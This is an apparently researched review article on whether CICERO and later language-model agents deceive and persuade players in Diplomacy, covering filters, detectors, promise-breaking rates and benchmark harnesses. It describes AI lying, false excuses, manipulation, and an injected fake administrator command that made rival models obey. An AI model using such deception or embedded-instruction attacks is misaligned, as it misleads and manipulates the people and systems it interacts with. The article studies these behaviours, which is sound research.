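Bakhtin and colleagues published enough figures for a rough estimate of how many such messages reached people. In their test of the intent filter, it accepted about 760 messages, of which 7, or 0.9 percent, were contradictions. At that rate, CICERO's 5,277 league messages would include about 50 contradictions. The estimate is about 180 if we start instead from the rate of about 7 percent that the experts found in unfiltered messages and allow for the filter.

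These numbers are rough, because the filter test used messages from an early version of CICERO and the experts rated positions chosen because they were interesting. Still, they suggest about one to five contradictory messages per game. Someone who searched all 40 games for the worst examples would probably find a few that looked like deliberate lies, even if CICERO's errors were random.

Most of these errors were probably not useful lies. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed how the filter performed in five games between copies of CICERO found no blocked contradiction that would have helped CICERO. But five games is a small sample, and the copies responded little to each other's messages.

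However, the errors may not have been random. When the language model wrote to England, it could see all of CICERO's conversations, including the one with Germany. It had learned from games between people, who often reassure a neighbour they have just agreed to attack, and it could have imitated this pattern.

CICERO's intents were supposed to prevent that, but the way Meta labelled the training messages left a gap. A labelling model predicted the sender's orders for each message from everything the sender had written or received up to that point. Suppose a human France had arranged with Germany to attack England and then promised England peace. From both conversations, the labelling model might predict peaceful orders that matched the promise, as the team intended. But if it predicted the attack arranged with Germany, the language model would learn to pair a planned attack with a friendly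 promise. The labelling model did very well on its test of 194 messages, but the published score doesn't show how it handled conversations like these.

The filter, which rejected messages that made CICERO's planned orders look less likely, may have had the same weakness. It works well for ordinary contradictions. If CICERO plans to hold in Paris and writes "I'm leaving Paris", the message makes holding look less likely, so the filter rejects it. But the filter relied on a model of human behaviour to estimate likelihood, so it could have been least reliable against the most conventional kind of lie. If people often reassure a neighbour just before attacking, a reassurance to England need not make an attack look less likely, particularly when the model's input includes the conversation with Germany.

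Meta trained only the labelling model on a "truthful" subset of the data. The language model's own training data included dishonest players, and *AI Deception* overlooks this when it says that Meta trained CICERO on the truthful subset.

### Promises with no plan behind them

CICERO's planner had no part in choosing the orders for later turns, and the intent filter didn't check them.

This matters for agreements such as a demilitarised zone or a non-aggression pact, which are of little use if they last only one turn. When CICERO agreed to leave Russia alone, the promise may well have matched its orders for that turn. For later turns, CICERO had only a prediction of what a person might do and would choose its orders when each turn came, so that part of the promise was empty.

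An empty promise, made with no plan behind it, can do as much harm as a lie. But it doesn't count as premeditated deception, because it conceals no conflicting plan. It also weakens the claim that CICERO's messages matched its plans, since CICERO often had no plan for later turns.

### Messages chosen to leave someone exposed

The strongest evidence for the critics' view is that CICERO chose to ask other players for whichever plausible orders best served its own plan.

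Suppose CICERO was already planning to attack the North Sea when it wrote to England. Of the orders England might plausibly give, those that moved its fleet away would help the attack most, so CICERO would tend to include them in the intent. The language model would then have to write a message consistent with England's fleet leaving. A person in that position might well write, "Go to Norway, I'll look after the North Sea." If the language model did the same, it would have written a lie to fit an aim that came from the planner.

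The value filter could also have helped by removing messages that would have made England suspicious, but it applied so rarely that it may have had no effect here.

This route would meet all three conditions for premeditated deception. CICERO would plan the attack before writing the assurance, still hold that plan while writing, and base the assurance on an intent it had chosen to help the attack. The accusation that CICERO planned to trick England into leaving itself undefended would fairly describe what its parts did together, even though nobody had programmed it to lie and no single part had decided to.

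The assurance would still have had to pass the intent filter, and its wording may have made that easier. CICERO promised help only if someone invaded, which revealed little about the orders it was going to submit. CICERO's last message also suggests that Germany may have made the move. If so, the invasion would not have appeared in the intent for England, because an intent contained orders only for CICERO and the player it was writing to.

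### Which explanation fits which episode

| Source of the message | North Sea | Demilitarised zone | Attack on Russia | Phone message | Would it be premeditated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO replanned between messages | Possible, with two changes of plan or separate plans on different machines | Fits well | Fits well | Does not apply | No |
| The text strayed from the intent | Fits | Possible | Possible | Fits; the intent did not cover the subject | Not by itself |
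| The promise concerned later turns | Possible, if the offer went beyond one turn | Fits well | Fits well | Does not apply | No |
| CICERO chose the message to leave the player exposed | Fits | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Yes, if CICERO already planned the attack and the message gave a false assurance |

The demilitarised zone is the easiest case to explain as a change of mind, because the agreement came before the proposal to attack. *AI Deception* cites it as an example of how CICERO "systematically betrayed its allies" when they stopped being useful. Showing that the betrayal was systematic would take more than one or two examples; it would require counting the agreements CICERO kept and broke, and comparing its record with those of the human players in the same games. A later study making this kind of comparison found CICERO less deceptive than human players, according to USC Viterbi's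 *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

CICERO's "To be honest" answer to Russia gives a reason for the change of plan, but it is not evidence for the defence because it does not show why CICERO attacked. The language model never received the planner's reasons or its predictions of other players' moves. It received orders and wrote an explanation that a person might give after submitting them. Bakhtin and colleagues say that the model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of moves, and they trained a classifier specifically to catch bad justifications. The planner may have expected Russia to attack, in which case the explanation may have been correct by luck.

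CICERO's phone message, an excuse about a girlfriend, was unrelated to any plan for the board. CICERO's developers knew that it invented details about its personal life, but their list of blocked phrases evidently did not cover this one. Park and colleagues may be right that the message made CICERO seem more human, but the planner did not measure how human CICERO seemed and could not specify such an excuse.

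The phone message was probably an accident, but Meta's team had planned the false impression it supported, that CICERO was human. According to the supplement to the CICERO paper, the team did not tell opponents about the program because it wanted to see how well CICERO could pass as a human and feared that players who knew would treat it differently. In earlier games without messages, some people had tried to identify the agent so that they could attack it. WebDiplomacy did tell its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, and after the experiment the team informed every participant and asked permission before publishing their conversations.

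### A rule too weak and a standard too strict

Part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone knew what CICERO had planned, because the two sides expect different things of an honest player.

Meta's rule was that a message should match CICERO's plan when CICERO sends it. The rule did not set how long CICERO had to keep the plan, or what CICERO should do when the plan changed. A person who followed only this rule would soon be known as a liar, even if each promise was sincere when they made it.

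Park and colleagues' requirement that a speaker also keep the promise seems too strict. If France agrees to a demilitarised zone and then sees Italy's fleets approaching, it may have a good reason to move into the zone. Suppose France writes to England, with several minutes left in the turn, "I can't keep to our deal, I need the Channel." France has broken a commitment, and England may be annoyed. But it would be odd to call this dishonest, because England has no false belief about what is coming and can still change its orders.

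A more sensible standard, between the two, is that an honest player should mean a promise when making it, should not reconsider it every time a slightly better option appears, and should warn the other side if the plan changes while there is still time to act. Human players don't always meet this standard, and the rules of Diplomacy don't require them to. But it distinguishes a change of mind that a partner could forgive from one that has the same effect as a lie.

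CICERO's design did badly on the second and third of these requirements. Its planner gave promises so little weight that a small gain could override them, and its value filter could remove a warning that would have helped the other player. Goff's comment to Vice is some evidence in the design's favour, since a program that usually answers direct questions honestly at least gives a suspicious partner a way to find out. He didn't give a figure for how often CICERO answered honestly.

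Under this standard, the demilitarised zone was a failure even if CICERO intended to honour the deal when it agreed to it, because it did not tell England that the deal was off before attacking. Premeditation would make the North Sea episode worse, but England had a fair complaint either way.

### The missing record

The best evidence would be the intents behind CICERO's messages. Judging the North Sea episode would require the orders CICERO was planning when it discussed the invasion with Germany and when it made the offer to England. The rejected candidate messages and their scores would also help.

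If the intent behind the offer had CICERO defending the North Sea, the offer was sincere and the deception was not premeditated. If the intents in both conversations had CICERO attacking, a change of mind cannot explain the offer. The orders that CICERO had chosen for England would then help to show whether the offer was a stray piece of text or served the attack. If those orders moved England's fleet away, the offer would be hard to explain as an innocent mistake.

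The public descriptions of the material Meta released do not confirm that it includes the intent behind each message. *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the guide that accompanies the code, lists the program, its trained models, and game records with visualisations, but does not specify whether the records contain intents. The records include only conversations with players who agreed to their release. A separate data deposit by Bakhtin and colleagues is a single archive named for the data behind the paper's figures and tables. Goff's remark that "you could see" CICERO meant its messages implies that someone could inspect the intents, but he did not say for which games.

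Even without the original intents, researchers could rerun the released models. They could load the North Sea position and the conversations up to the moment before CICERO wrote to England, then have the planner choose its orders a hundred times. The planner samples randomly, so the runs would not all match the original, but they would show which plans were likely. If CICERO planned an attack in 95 runs, it would be hard to argue that it had sincerely decided to defend England. If the runs split evenly, a change of mind or a disagreement between machines would be quite plausible.

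A second test could remove the conversation with Germany and have the language model write to England again with the same intent. If it offered England protection as often as it did with that conversation included, the offer was probably routine reassurance. If the offer became much rarer, the model had been responding to the scheme with Germany, perhaps by imitating people who reassure their victims. The main obstacle is that some players did not consent to publication, so their conversations may be missing from the record. The planner would then have less information than CICERO had during the game, and might choose a different plan for that reason alone.

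## How well CICERO persuaded and deceived people when it was measured

Meta's league records show that CICERO won points, but not whether its messages changed anyone's orders. To measure this, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games and recorded each player's planned orders before the talking began. CICERO won most of these games, but it persuaded people about half as often as human players did. By the researchers' measure, it also broke fewer promises per message than human players, yet its opponents suspected it of lying more often than they suspected each other.

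### Games with the plans recorded

Each game had two to four human players, and copies of CICERO took the other seats. Over the 24 games, people filled 69 seats and CICERO filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 a game. A typical game lasted fourteen movement turns. Players had ten minutes to talk in each turn, twice as long as in Meta's league. CICERO sent 20,270 of the 27,665 messages.

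Meta had not told CICERO's opponents that they were playing against a program, but these players knew in advance that they would be. Before each round of talks, they entered the orders they intended to give, and the researchers logged CICERO's intended orders from its planner. The human players marked every message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and every message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which of their opponents were programs.

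Players became good at guessing which opponents were programs. Their average F-score, which combines how many of the programs a player spots with how many of the player's accusations are right, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. Even people facing CICERO for the first time reached 0.77. The results below therefore come from people who often knew their opponent was a machine, and they may have treated it differently than Meta's unsuspecting opponents did.

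### Two formulas

To compare messages with orders, the researchers trained a parser to identify which orders each message was about. It turns English messages into Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a notation for who does what to whom in a sentence. In their main example, England tells Germany that it can take St Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden next turn, and offers support. The parser has to infer that a German fleet would move from the Skagerrak to Sweden with support from England's fleet in Norway.

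Let *m* be an order that player *i* has said it will give, including one it has agreed to at someone else's request, and let *F*ᵢ be the orders that *i* finally submits. A broken commitment is then

*B* = 1 if *m* ∉ *F*ᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

If Germany agrees to enter Sweden but attacks Norway instead, the move to Sweden is missing from its final orders, so *B* = 1. The result is the same whether Germany lied, changed its mind or typed the wrong order.

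For persuasion, let *m* be an order that *i* suggests to *j*, and let *I*ⱼ be the orders that *j* entered before the talks. Then

*P* = 1 if *m* ∈ *F*ⱼ and *m* ∉ *I*ⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose Germany first enters a move to the North Sea, England suggests Sweden, and Germany then goes to Sweden. This counts as persuasion, so *P* = 1. If Germany had entered a move to Sweden from the start, *P* would be 0, even if Germany would have gone elsewhere without England's offer of support. *P* is also 1 if Germany switched to Sweden for reasons of its own.

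### What CICERO and the people did

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. Copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. CICERO's advantage is clearer in the supply centres. It finished with more centres than people did in every one of the seven powers, from 0.2 more as Italy to 6.9 more as Austria. Averaged over the powers, it ended with 6.0 centres and people with 3.3.

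| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 7.0% |
| Person to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

People and CICERO each tried to persuade someone in about 8 percent of their messages, but people succeeded with other people almost twice as often as CICERO did. CICERO was also hard to persuade, whoever was writing to it. Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, told USC Viterbi that it "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying".

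CICERO broke fewer commitments per message than people did, partly because it wrote more messages. It averaged 205 messages per seat, while people averaged 107. Per seat, they broke nearly the same number of commitments in a game, 1.3 for CICERO and 1.4 for people.

The rates are also calculated from messages that include ones with no promises. When the researchers labelled 8,878 utterances from earlier human games by hand, half had no content about moves. If a larger share of CICERO's messages than of people's were small talk or questions, its rate would be lower even if its promises were no more reliable. May said that CICERO's messages repeated what earlier Diplomacy players had said and did not reflect what CICERO was doing. That is hard to reconcile with a rate of 0.76 percent unless most of the messages contained no commitment that software could check.

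### What the detector missed

Experts checked the broken-commitment detector on 4,792 messages. It flagged 39, and the experts agreed with 20 of them, a precision of 0.51. It missed 8 other broken commitments, for a recall of 0.71. The persuasion detector had a higher precision, 0.81, and a similar recall, 0.72.

The 19 false alarms came from 4,764 messages without a broken commitment, a rate of about 0.4 percent. This is more than half of CICERO's measured rate towards people. If the detector made errors equally often with every sender, the true rate *r* would satisfy

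measured rate = 0.71*r* + 0.004(1 − *r*).

Solving this gives about 0.5 percent for CICERO's messages to people, 1.2 percent for people's messages to CICERO and 1.6 percent for messages between people. On that assumption, the errors make CICERO's advantage look smaller than it is. But the test pooled messages from people and programs, and the parser may have misread people more often. In one case, Italy agreed to retreat to Budapest if it lost Serbia, and the parser took this as a promise to move to Serbia. If most such mistakes were in people's messages, the real gap would be smaller than the measured one.

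A more serious problem is that the detector looks only for specific orders and looks back only one message. It missed a false promise by a person playing Italy, who told CICERO's Turkey that he was open to working together against Austria, because the promise named no order. It also missed a set-up in which Germany and France discussed their moves at length and agreed to demilitarise their border, after which Germany entered the Ruhr.

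*AI Deception* accuses CICERO of false friendship and long set-ups. The detector would probably have missed CICERO's offer to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea, because the offer was conditional and named no unit. The low rate is good evidence that CICERO usually kept its word about particular moves, but weak evidence against the accusation.

CICERO's recorded plans could help show whether it planned to break its promises. If a promised order was in its plans at the start of the turn but not at the end, CICERO probably changed its mind. If the order was missing both times, CICERO may never have intended to give it. Wongkamjan and colleagues combine these cases in their published rates. Separating them would narrow down the possible cases of premeditation but would not prove any of them.

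### Lies people told and lies they suspected

The lie labels follow *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), in which Denis Peskov and colleagues had people mark their own lies in twelve games played only by humans. Players marked 842 of the 17,289 messages, or 4.9 percent, as lies. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorted these lies by keyword. About a third, 286, concerned moves. Smaller categories covered feigned loyalty, false excuses and withheld information, and 459 lies fitted none of the categories. Comparing messages with orders cannot expose every lie. In an example from *PU-Lie* (2025), which trains a lie detector on the same games, Italy reminds another player that they are friends and says it has been truthful all game.

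In the 24 games with CICERO, people marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, or 4.3 percent, close to the earlier figure. They told 273 of these lies to CICERO and 45 to each other, which is 5.3 percent of their messages to CICERO and 2.0 percent of their messages to each other. The study instead reports both counts as shares of all the messages people sent, 3.7 and 0.6 percent. The difference then looks sixfold, partly because people wrote to CICERO more than twice as often as to each other. The researchers suggest that people lied more to CICERO because they expected it not to hold a grudge.

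People judged 14.4 percent of CICERO's messages to be lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. These judgements are a poor guide to who was lying. Senders' own labels are available for the messages between people. Recipients suspected 162 of those messages were lies and senders admitted to 45, but only five messages were both suspected and admitted. Random guessing at the same rate would have found about three of the admitted lies. The 14.4 percent is therefore better evidence of how much people distrusted CICERO than of how often it lied.

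A survey after the games supports this finding. Players agreed in 45 percent of the 42 responses that the humans had communicated transparently, but in only 17 percent that the AIs had. In just over half, they disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs. Some of CICERO's weakness at persuasion may come from this distrust rather than from its wording, but the two are hard to separate when players know that a program is playing.

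Experts also reviewed 1,611 messages that people had sent in four of the games. The senders had marked 75 as lies and the experts identified 16, but only three messages were marked as lies by both. One reason for the mismatch is that some people meant what they said and later went back on it. For example, the player controlling England wrote that they were holding London and marked the message as true, then moved the army to Edinburgh.

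### Silence followed by an excuse

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on CICERO, of a behavior that neither count would include. He says CICERO often stopped writing to a player once it had chosen a plan that the player would dislike. Its candidate messages were honest about the plan, and the value filter rejected all of them because sending them would hurt CICERO's position. It sometimes went quiet in the same way after an ally rejected its proposal and suggested something worse for CICERO.

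CICERO often began the next turn by apologizing, saying it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra thinks it picked this up from human players, who often say such things after a silence. People frequently accepted the excuse and kept working with CICERO, which by then had a better position. The trick stopped working well if CICERO repeated it on the same player.

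This is one person's recollection, with no count of how often it happened. It also goes beyond the published design, in which the value filter never discarded every candidate, so other filters may have contributed to the silences. But if the account is right, CICERO gained something from language that the detector could not register, because silence makes no commitment to break and the excuse was about the past rather than any future order. The excuse was also false, since CICERO had planned the move and kept quiet about it.

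### Offers that are too good to be true

The same research group has since tried to detect deceptive proposals before anyone acts on them. *Should I Trust You?* describes its method, CTRL-D, which uses CICERO's value function to estimate what would happen if the sender of a proposal broke its word.

Suppose player *j* asks player *i* to give the orders *p*ᵢ and promises to give *p*ⱼ in return. Player *i* had been planning *a*ᵢ, and *j* might secretly prefer *a*ⱼ. If *u* is a player's expected score, CTRL-D calculates

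bait = *u*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ)

switch = *u*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) − *u*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ)

edge = *u*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ) − *u*ⱼ(*a*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ).

The bait is what the recipient would gain if the offer were honest, the switch is what the recipient would lose if it were dishonest, and the edge is what the sender would gain if the deception worked.

In an invented example, France asks England to send its fleet to Norway and promises to stay out of the Channel, which England had planned to guard. England expects a score of 0.20 if it goes and France keeps its word, 0.16 if it stays on guard and France keeps its word, and 0.09 if it goes and France attacks. The bait is 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, and the switch is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11. An attack is worth 0.24 to France if the fleet leaves and 0.17 if it stays, so the edge is 0.07. An honest proposal can also have a large edge, so a classifier combines the three numbers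 with the wording of the message.

On 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, 80 of them lies, CTRL-D flagged 20 messages and was right about 19, which gave it a precision of 0.95 but a recall of only 0.24. Most of the lies it missed contained no proposal that the parser could extract, so CTRL-D can warn a player about a suspicious request but offers little protection against false friendship. A small language model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 45.5 percent of the messages when the researchers asked it to judge them directly, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies.

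The researchers also ran CTRL-D on Meta's much larger collection of games, which includes CICERO's. It flagged 1.4 percent of the messages, and human reviewers confirmed 73 percent of the flags by comparing the promises with the final orders. The published figures don't separate CICERO's messages from people's. Separate figures would be useful because CICERO chose what to ask of other players partly by how much it would gain, which is close to what the edge measures.

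### When copies of CICERO talk to each other

Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether CICERO's messages helped it in games without people. They ran 180 games, each among seven copies of CICERO, three of which could send messages while the other four played in silence. In 60 games, the three copies wrote in ordinary English. In another 60, only messages that the parser could turn into game actions went through. In the last 60, each message was picked at random from old human games, matched only for the sender's and recipient's countries and the year.

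The kind of message made almost no difference. Compared with random messages, the best setting, in which only the game actions went through, added 0.2 supply centres (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the middling power, added 2.8. The results give no sign that sending meaningful messages helped players, though the interval allows a gain of nearly one centre, which would matter when the average player has just under five.

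Talk may still be useful against people, who respond to messages more than the recipients here did. Those recipients were copies of CICERO, which adopted only 7 percent of each other's suggestions. The copies shared one planner and one prediction of human play, so they could anticipate much of each other's behaviour without being told, and had less to learn from a message than people do. People would presumably also notice if an ally's messages were random and stop trusting that ally, a reaction that isn't built into CICERO. The imitating agents in Meta's simulations, by contrast, responded strongly to messages, so the value of talk in a simulation depends heavily on which agents receive it.

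Among human players, talk does correlate with success. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human games on webDiplomacy, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of the eight tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24. Discussing moves had the highest, but it accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in gains. Success may also partly cause the talk, since a player who is doing well has more units to discuss and more neighbours who want to talk.

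### CICERO as an adviser

A later experiment comes closer to separating the effect of CICERO's moves from the effect of its messages. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned CICERO into an adviser called PHOLUS, which showed players the moves or messages CICERO would have chosen in their place. The study covered twelve games with 41 players, some of them complete beginners. Every turn, the researchers randomly assigned each player to receive suggested moves, suggested messages, both, or neither.

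Players gained slightly more centres when they saw suggested moves, and most when they saw both moves and messages. They did worse with suggested messages alone. The effects were small (having no advice lowered the predicted gain by about 0.05 centres per turn), but they suggest that CICERO's messages helped mainly when players also saw its suggested moves. Some players complained that the suggested messages did not fit their alliances and intentions, which may be why messages alone hurt their results.

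| Advice accepted | Beginners | Experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 32.6% | 6.4% |
| Messages | 6.3% | 3.4% |

People were much more willing to use CICERO's moves than its messages. The acceptance rates somewhat understate its influence, because players often rewrote suggestions in their own words, and Gu and colleagues found that just reading the advice could help. But some suggestions were poor diplomacy. In one game, a person playing Italy took Warsaw from Russia. When Russia asked why, PHOLUS suggested replying "I thought you were lying". The player ignored this, asked Turkey for support instead, and kept Warsaw.

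### How much of the success came through messages

If about 8 percent of CICERO's 6,960 messages to people were attempts at persuasion, and 10.9 percent of those attempts succeeded, CICERO changed people's orders roughly 60 times in 24 games. That is an average of less than one success per CICERO seat in a fourteen-turn game. One changed order can decide a game, but so few successes seem unlikely to explain most of CICERO's lead of almost three supply centres.

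This estimate leaves out what the persuasion formula can't count, such as reassurance that keeps a neighbour from changing plans, goodwill that helps several turns later, and the excuses that Zijlstra remembers. It also comes from games in which people knew about the program and distrusted it. In Meta's league, where players did not know about it, conversation brought CICERO somewhat more coordinated support than its plans without conversation would have.

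The evidence suggests that CICERO won mainly through its orders, and that free text added a modest amount of cooperation and forgiveness. Its planner descended from agents that already beat strong players in games without messages, and people who used its moves did better than people who used only its messages. Nobody has published the most direct test, which would have CICERO and a version without free text each play against humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed five to ten games with CICERO's messages limited to information about moves. This would be a fairer comparison than silencing CICERO completely, since people might turn on a player who never answers them.

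CICERO did not train on the results of its own conversations, and a negotiator that did might persuade people far more often. Research is moving in that direction. The CV of Wongkamjan, the study's lead author, lists a project in progress that uses rewards to improve AI negotiators in Diplomacy and in bargaining between buyers and sellers.

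## General language models as Diplomacy players

CICERO's planner chose the moves, and its language model put them into words. Newer programs use one general-purpose language model to read a written description of the board, make a plan, negotiate and write the orders. They have no counterpart to CICERO's intents, which tied each message to planned orders. If the model promises Austria that it will stay out of Trieste and then attacks it, no filter has compared the promise with the plan.

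A general-purpose model also has much broader knowledge than CICERO, and anything it has learned about history, law, software or human psychology can turn up in its messages. Its tactics are often poor, though, because nobody has trained it to play.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model, DipLLM, to play no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot exchange messages. DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking account of the orders it has already chosen. The researchers report that it beat CICERO at the no-press game with 1.5 percent as much training data. Despite its language model's broad knowledge, DipLLM can act only by giving orders to its units.

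### Richelieu

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an early full-press player built around general models such as GPT-4. Each turn, the model judges which players are its friends and enemies and sets short-term goals. It looks up similar positions in a memory of past games and revises the goals based on what happened in them. Then it negotiates and writes its orders.

Richelieu used no human games. Its designers filled its memory with experience by having copies of it play all seven countries. Its language model could already use English, so self-play only had to add to that memory.

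Before writing a message, Richelieu considers whether the other player is lying, what that player really wants, whether the player is an enemy, and whether deceiving them is necessary. Guan and colleagues say they guide the agent to "attempt to deceive enemies", so when Richelieu lies, it may just be following instructions. They report that it outperformed CICERO.

### A harness for any model

*Democratizing Diplomacy*, which first appeared in August 2025, describes a harness, software that connects a language model to the game. Duffy and colleagues wanted it to work with any model, without special training, so they worked hard to describe the board in words. For an Italian army in Venice, the description lists the neighbouring provinces and who controls them, the nearest foreign unit (an Austrian fleet in Trieste) and the nearest supply centres Italy could take. The prompt, all the text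 the model receives, also contains the legal orders, recent moves, the model's current goals and its rating of every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.

In the benchmark games, each turn began with three rounds of messages, private or public. The harness then had the model summarise the negotiations in a private diary, including which moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to make them. The prompt included a warning that the model would not see the full conversation when it wrote its orders, so the summary had to include anything important. If a model took more than 30 seconds or returned an unusable response, the harness retried the request, and eventually ordered the model's units to hold.

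Unlike CICERO, a model in this harness negotiates before writing down what it intends to do. Its earlier goals and diary entries may influence what it says, but they don't have to.

For their main comparison, Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. They scored each game as

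score = *Y* + *C* + *W*.

*Y* is the number of years the model survived after 1900, up to 25, and *C* is the number of centres it held at that point. *W* is the number of years left before 1925 if the model won, and zero otherwise. A model that survives to 1925 with ten centres scores 35, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. Mistral-Small scored 31.1 and Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, scored 29.4. Survival alone is worth 25 points, so Gemma's score is what France would get for lasting to the end with four or five centres. Larger models generally did better, but the margins of error for the top six overlapped, and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored less than a Llama model with 70 billion. Between 6 and 14 percent of the orders were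 invalid. The models date from mid-2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Messages seem to have affected which model did best less than one might expect, and may even have hurt o3's performance. When Duffy and colleagues repeated the test without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by a statistically significant 3.1 points. With messages, the gap was 0.65 points and could easily have been chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it reluctant to attack them. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the two gaps differed, and 20 games per model is a small sample.

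### Who was persuaded

To study persuasion, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in the spring of 1920 in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one turn of negotiations to improve its standing, and the researchers told it which method to use. The methods were reasoning, apologizing sincerely, lying, appealing to empathy, appealing to fairness, and a "jailbreak", in which Turkey's messages included a fake administrator's command telling the recipient to obey. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1-mini each played Turkey in 20 trials per method. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy.

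The jailbreak succeeded 31 percent of the time, and lying succeeded 11 percent of the time. Apologies also worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, which had little or no effect. GPT-4.1-mini could not produce a significant shift without the jailbreak.

The experiment used only language models, with Mistral-Small playing every power except Turkey in every trial. Duffy and colleagues state that their work involved no human subjects and acknowledge that other models might respond differently. An attempt counted as a success if it changed how Mistral-Small rated Turkey, whether or not Mistral-Small's orders changed. The 11 percent success rate for lying is therefore hardly comparable to CICERO's 10.9 percent success rate with people, which counted changed orders.

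The jailbreak result shows a weakness that people don't have in the same form. A person would read the fake command as a strange message from Turkey, but a language model receives its real instructions and other players' messages as text in the same prompt, so it may mistake a message for an instruction. A player can then influence the model without offering it any reason to cooperate.

### Aggressive prompts and broken promises

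With the original prompt, many models played timidly. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9 percent of the time, which wastes most of a turn. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt in three stages, each more aggressive than the last. In the final version, they told the models that holding never wins and that their units were "conquistadors, not castle guards". This cut Mistral-Small's hold rate to 24.1 percent. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with this prompt, up from three. The new prompts also explained support orders better and gave better examples of them, so the aggressive wording may not account for the whole improvement.

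Duffy and colleagues then measured how often four models broke their promises over eight games per model. One copy of GPT-4o picked out promises from the messages, and another judged whether the model's next orders kept them. Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2 percent.

| Share of promises broken | To stay neutral | To defend or not attack | To join an attack | To give support |
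|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

These rates are shares of promises, so they cannot be compared with CICERO's 0.76 percent, which was a share of all its messages to people.

Duffy and colleagues read the pattern as a sign that models understand how much each commitment would restrict them and break the most restrictive ones. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep. A model can stay neutral by doing nothing, and these models often did nothing. Supporting an ally requires an order that precisely matches the ally's, and the models struggled with such orders. The judges counted a failure to give promised support as a broken promise, so the last two columns probably include many blunders.

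Blunders are less likely to explain why Kimi-K2 broke so many promises to defend or not attack. It broke almost half of them, while Gemini broke less than a fifth of its own. Kimi-K2 also promised more joint attacks, which every model often failed to deliver, but this explains little of the difference between the two models. With Gemini's mix of the four kinds of promise, Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48 percent of its promises.

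Duffy and colleagues describe two of Kimi-K2's games in detail. In one, Kimi-K2 played France and threatened to invade Devstral-Small's Italy unless Italy pulled back two armies. Italy complied, but France later invaded. In the other, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it had a reasonable defence. Russia went on to destroy Turkey. Near the end, o3 asked Turkey to disband its last fleet in return for an honourable exit and a promise not to pester it "in any future games". Kimi-K2 accepted and passed on information about Italy as a parting gift.

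Two games with different countries and positions can't establish Duffy and colleagues' conclusion that Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. But o3's offer about treatment in games that might never take place shows how easily a general model can bargain with things that are not on the board.

### The public games of 2025

Alex Duffy had introduced the project publicly in June 2025 through the media company Every, which streamed games between models on Twitch. Every's *AI Diplomacy* lists 18 models, seven of which played at a time. Each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase.

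Duffy reported that o3 schemed and manipulated other models, while Anthropic's Claude models often chose peace over victory. The organisers' launch note on Product Hunt, *AI Diplomacy*, called o3 a "master manipulator" and said that Claude 4 Opus "refused to betray anyone", even when it was losing. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* also divided the models into manipulators and pacifists. According to Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?*, o3 won most of the 15 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro won one, and DeepSeek's R1 nearly won more than once.

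The organisers wrote these impressions to attract an audience and gave no count of lies or refusals. A later measurement by Duffy and colleagues does fit the description of Claude. They found that all the models except Claude Opus 4 came to rate the other powers as enemies as they gained centres.

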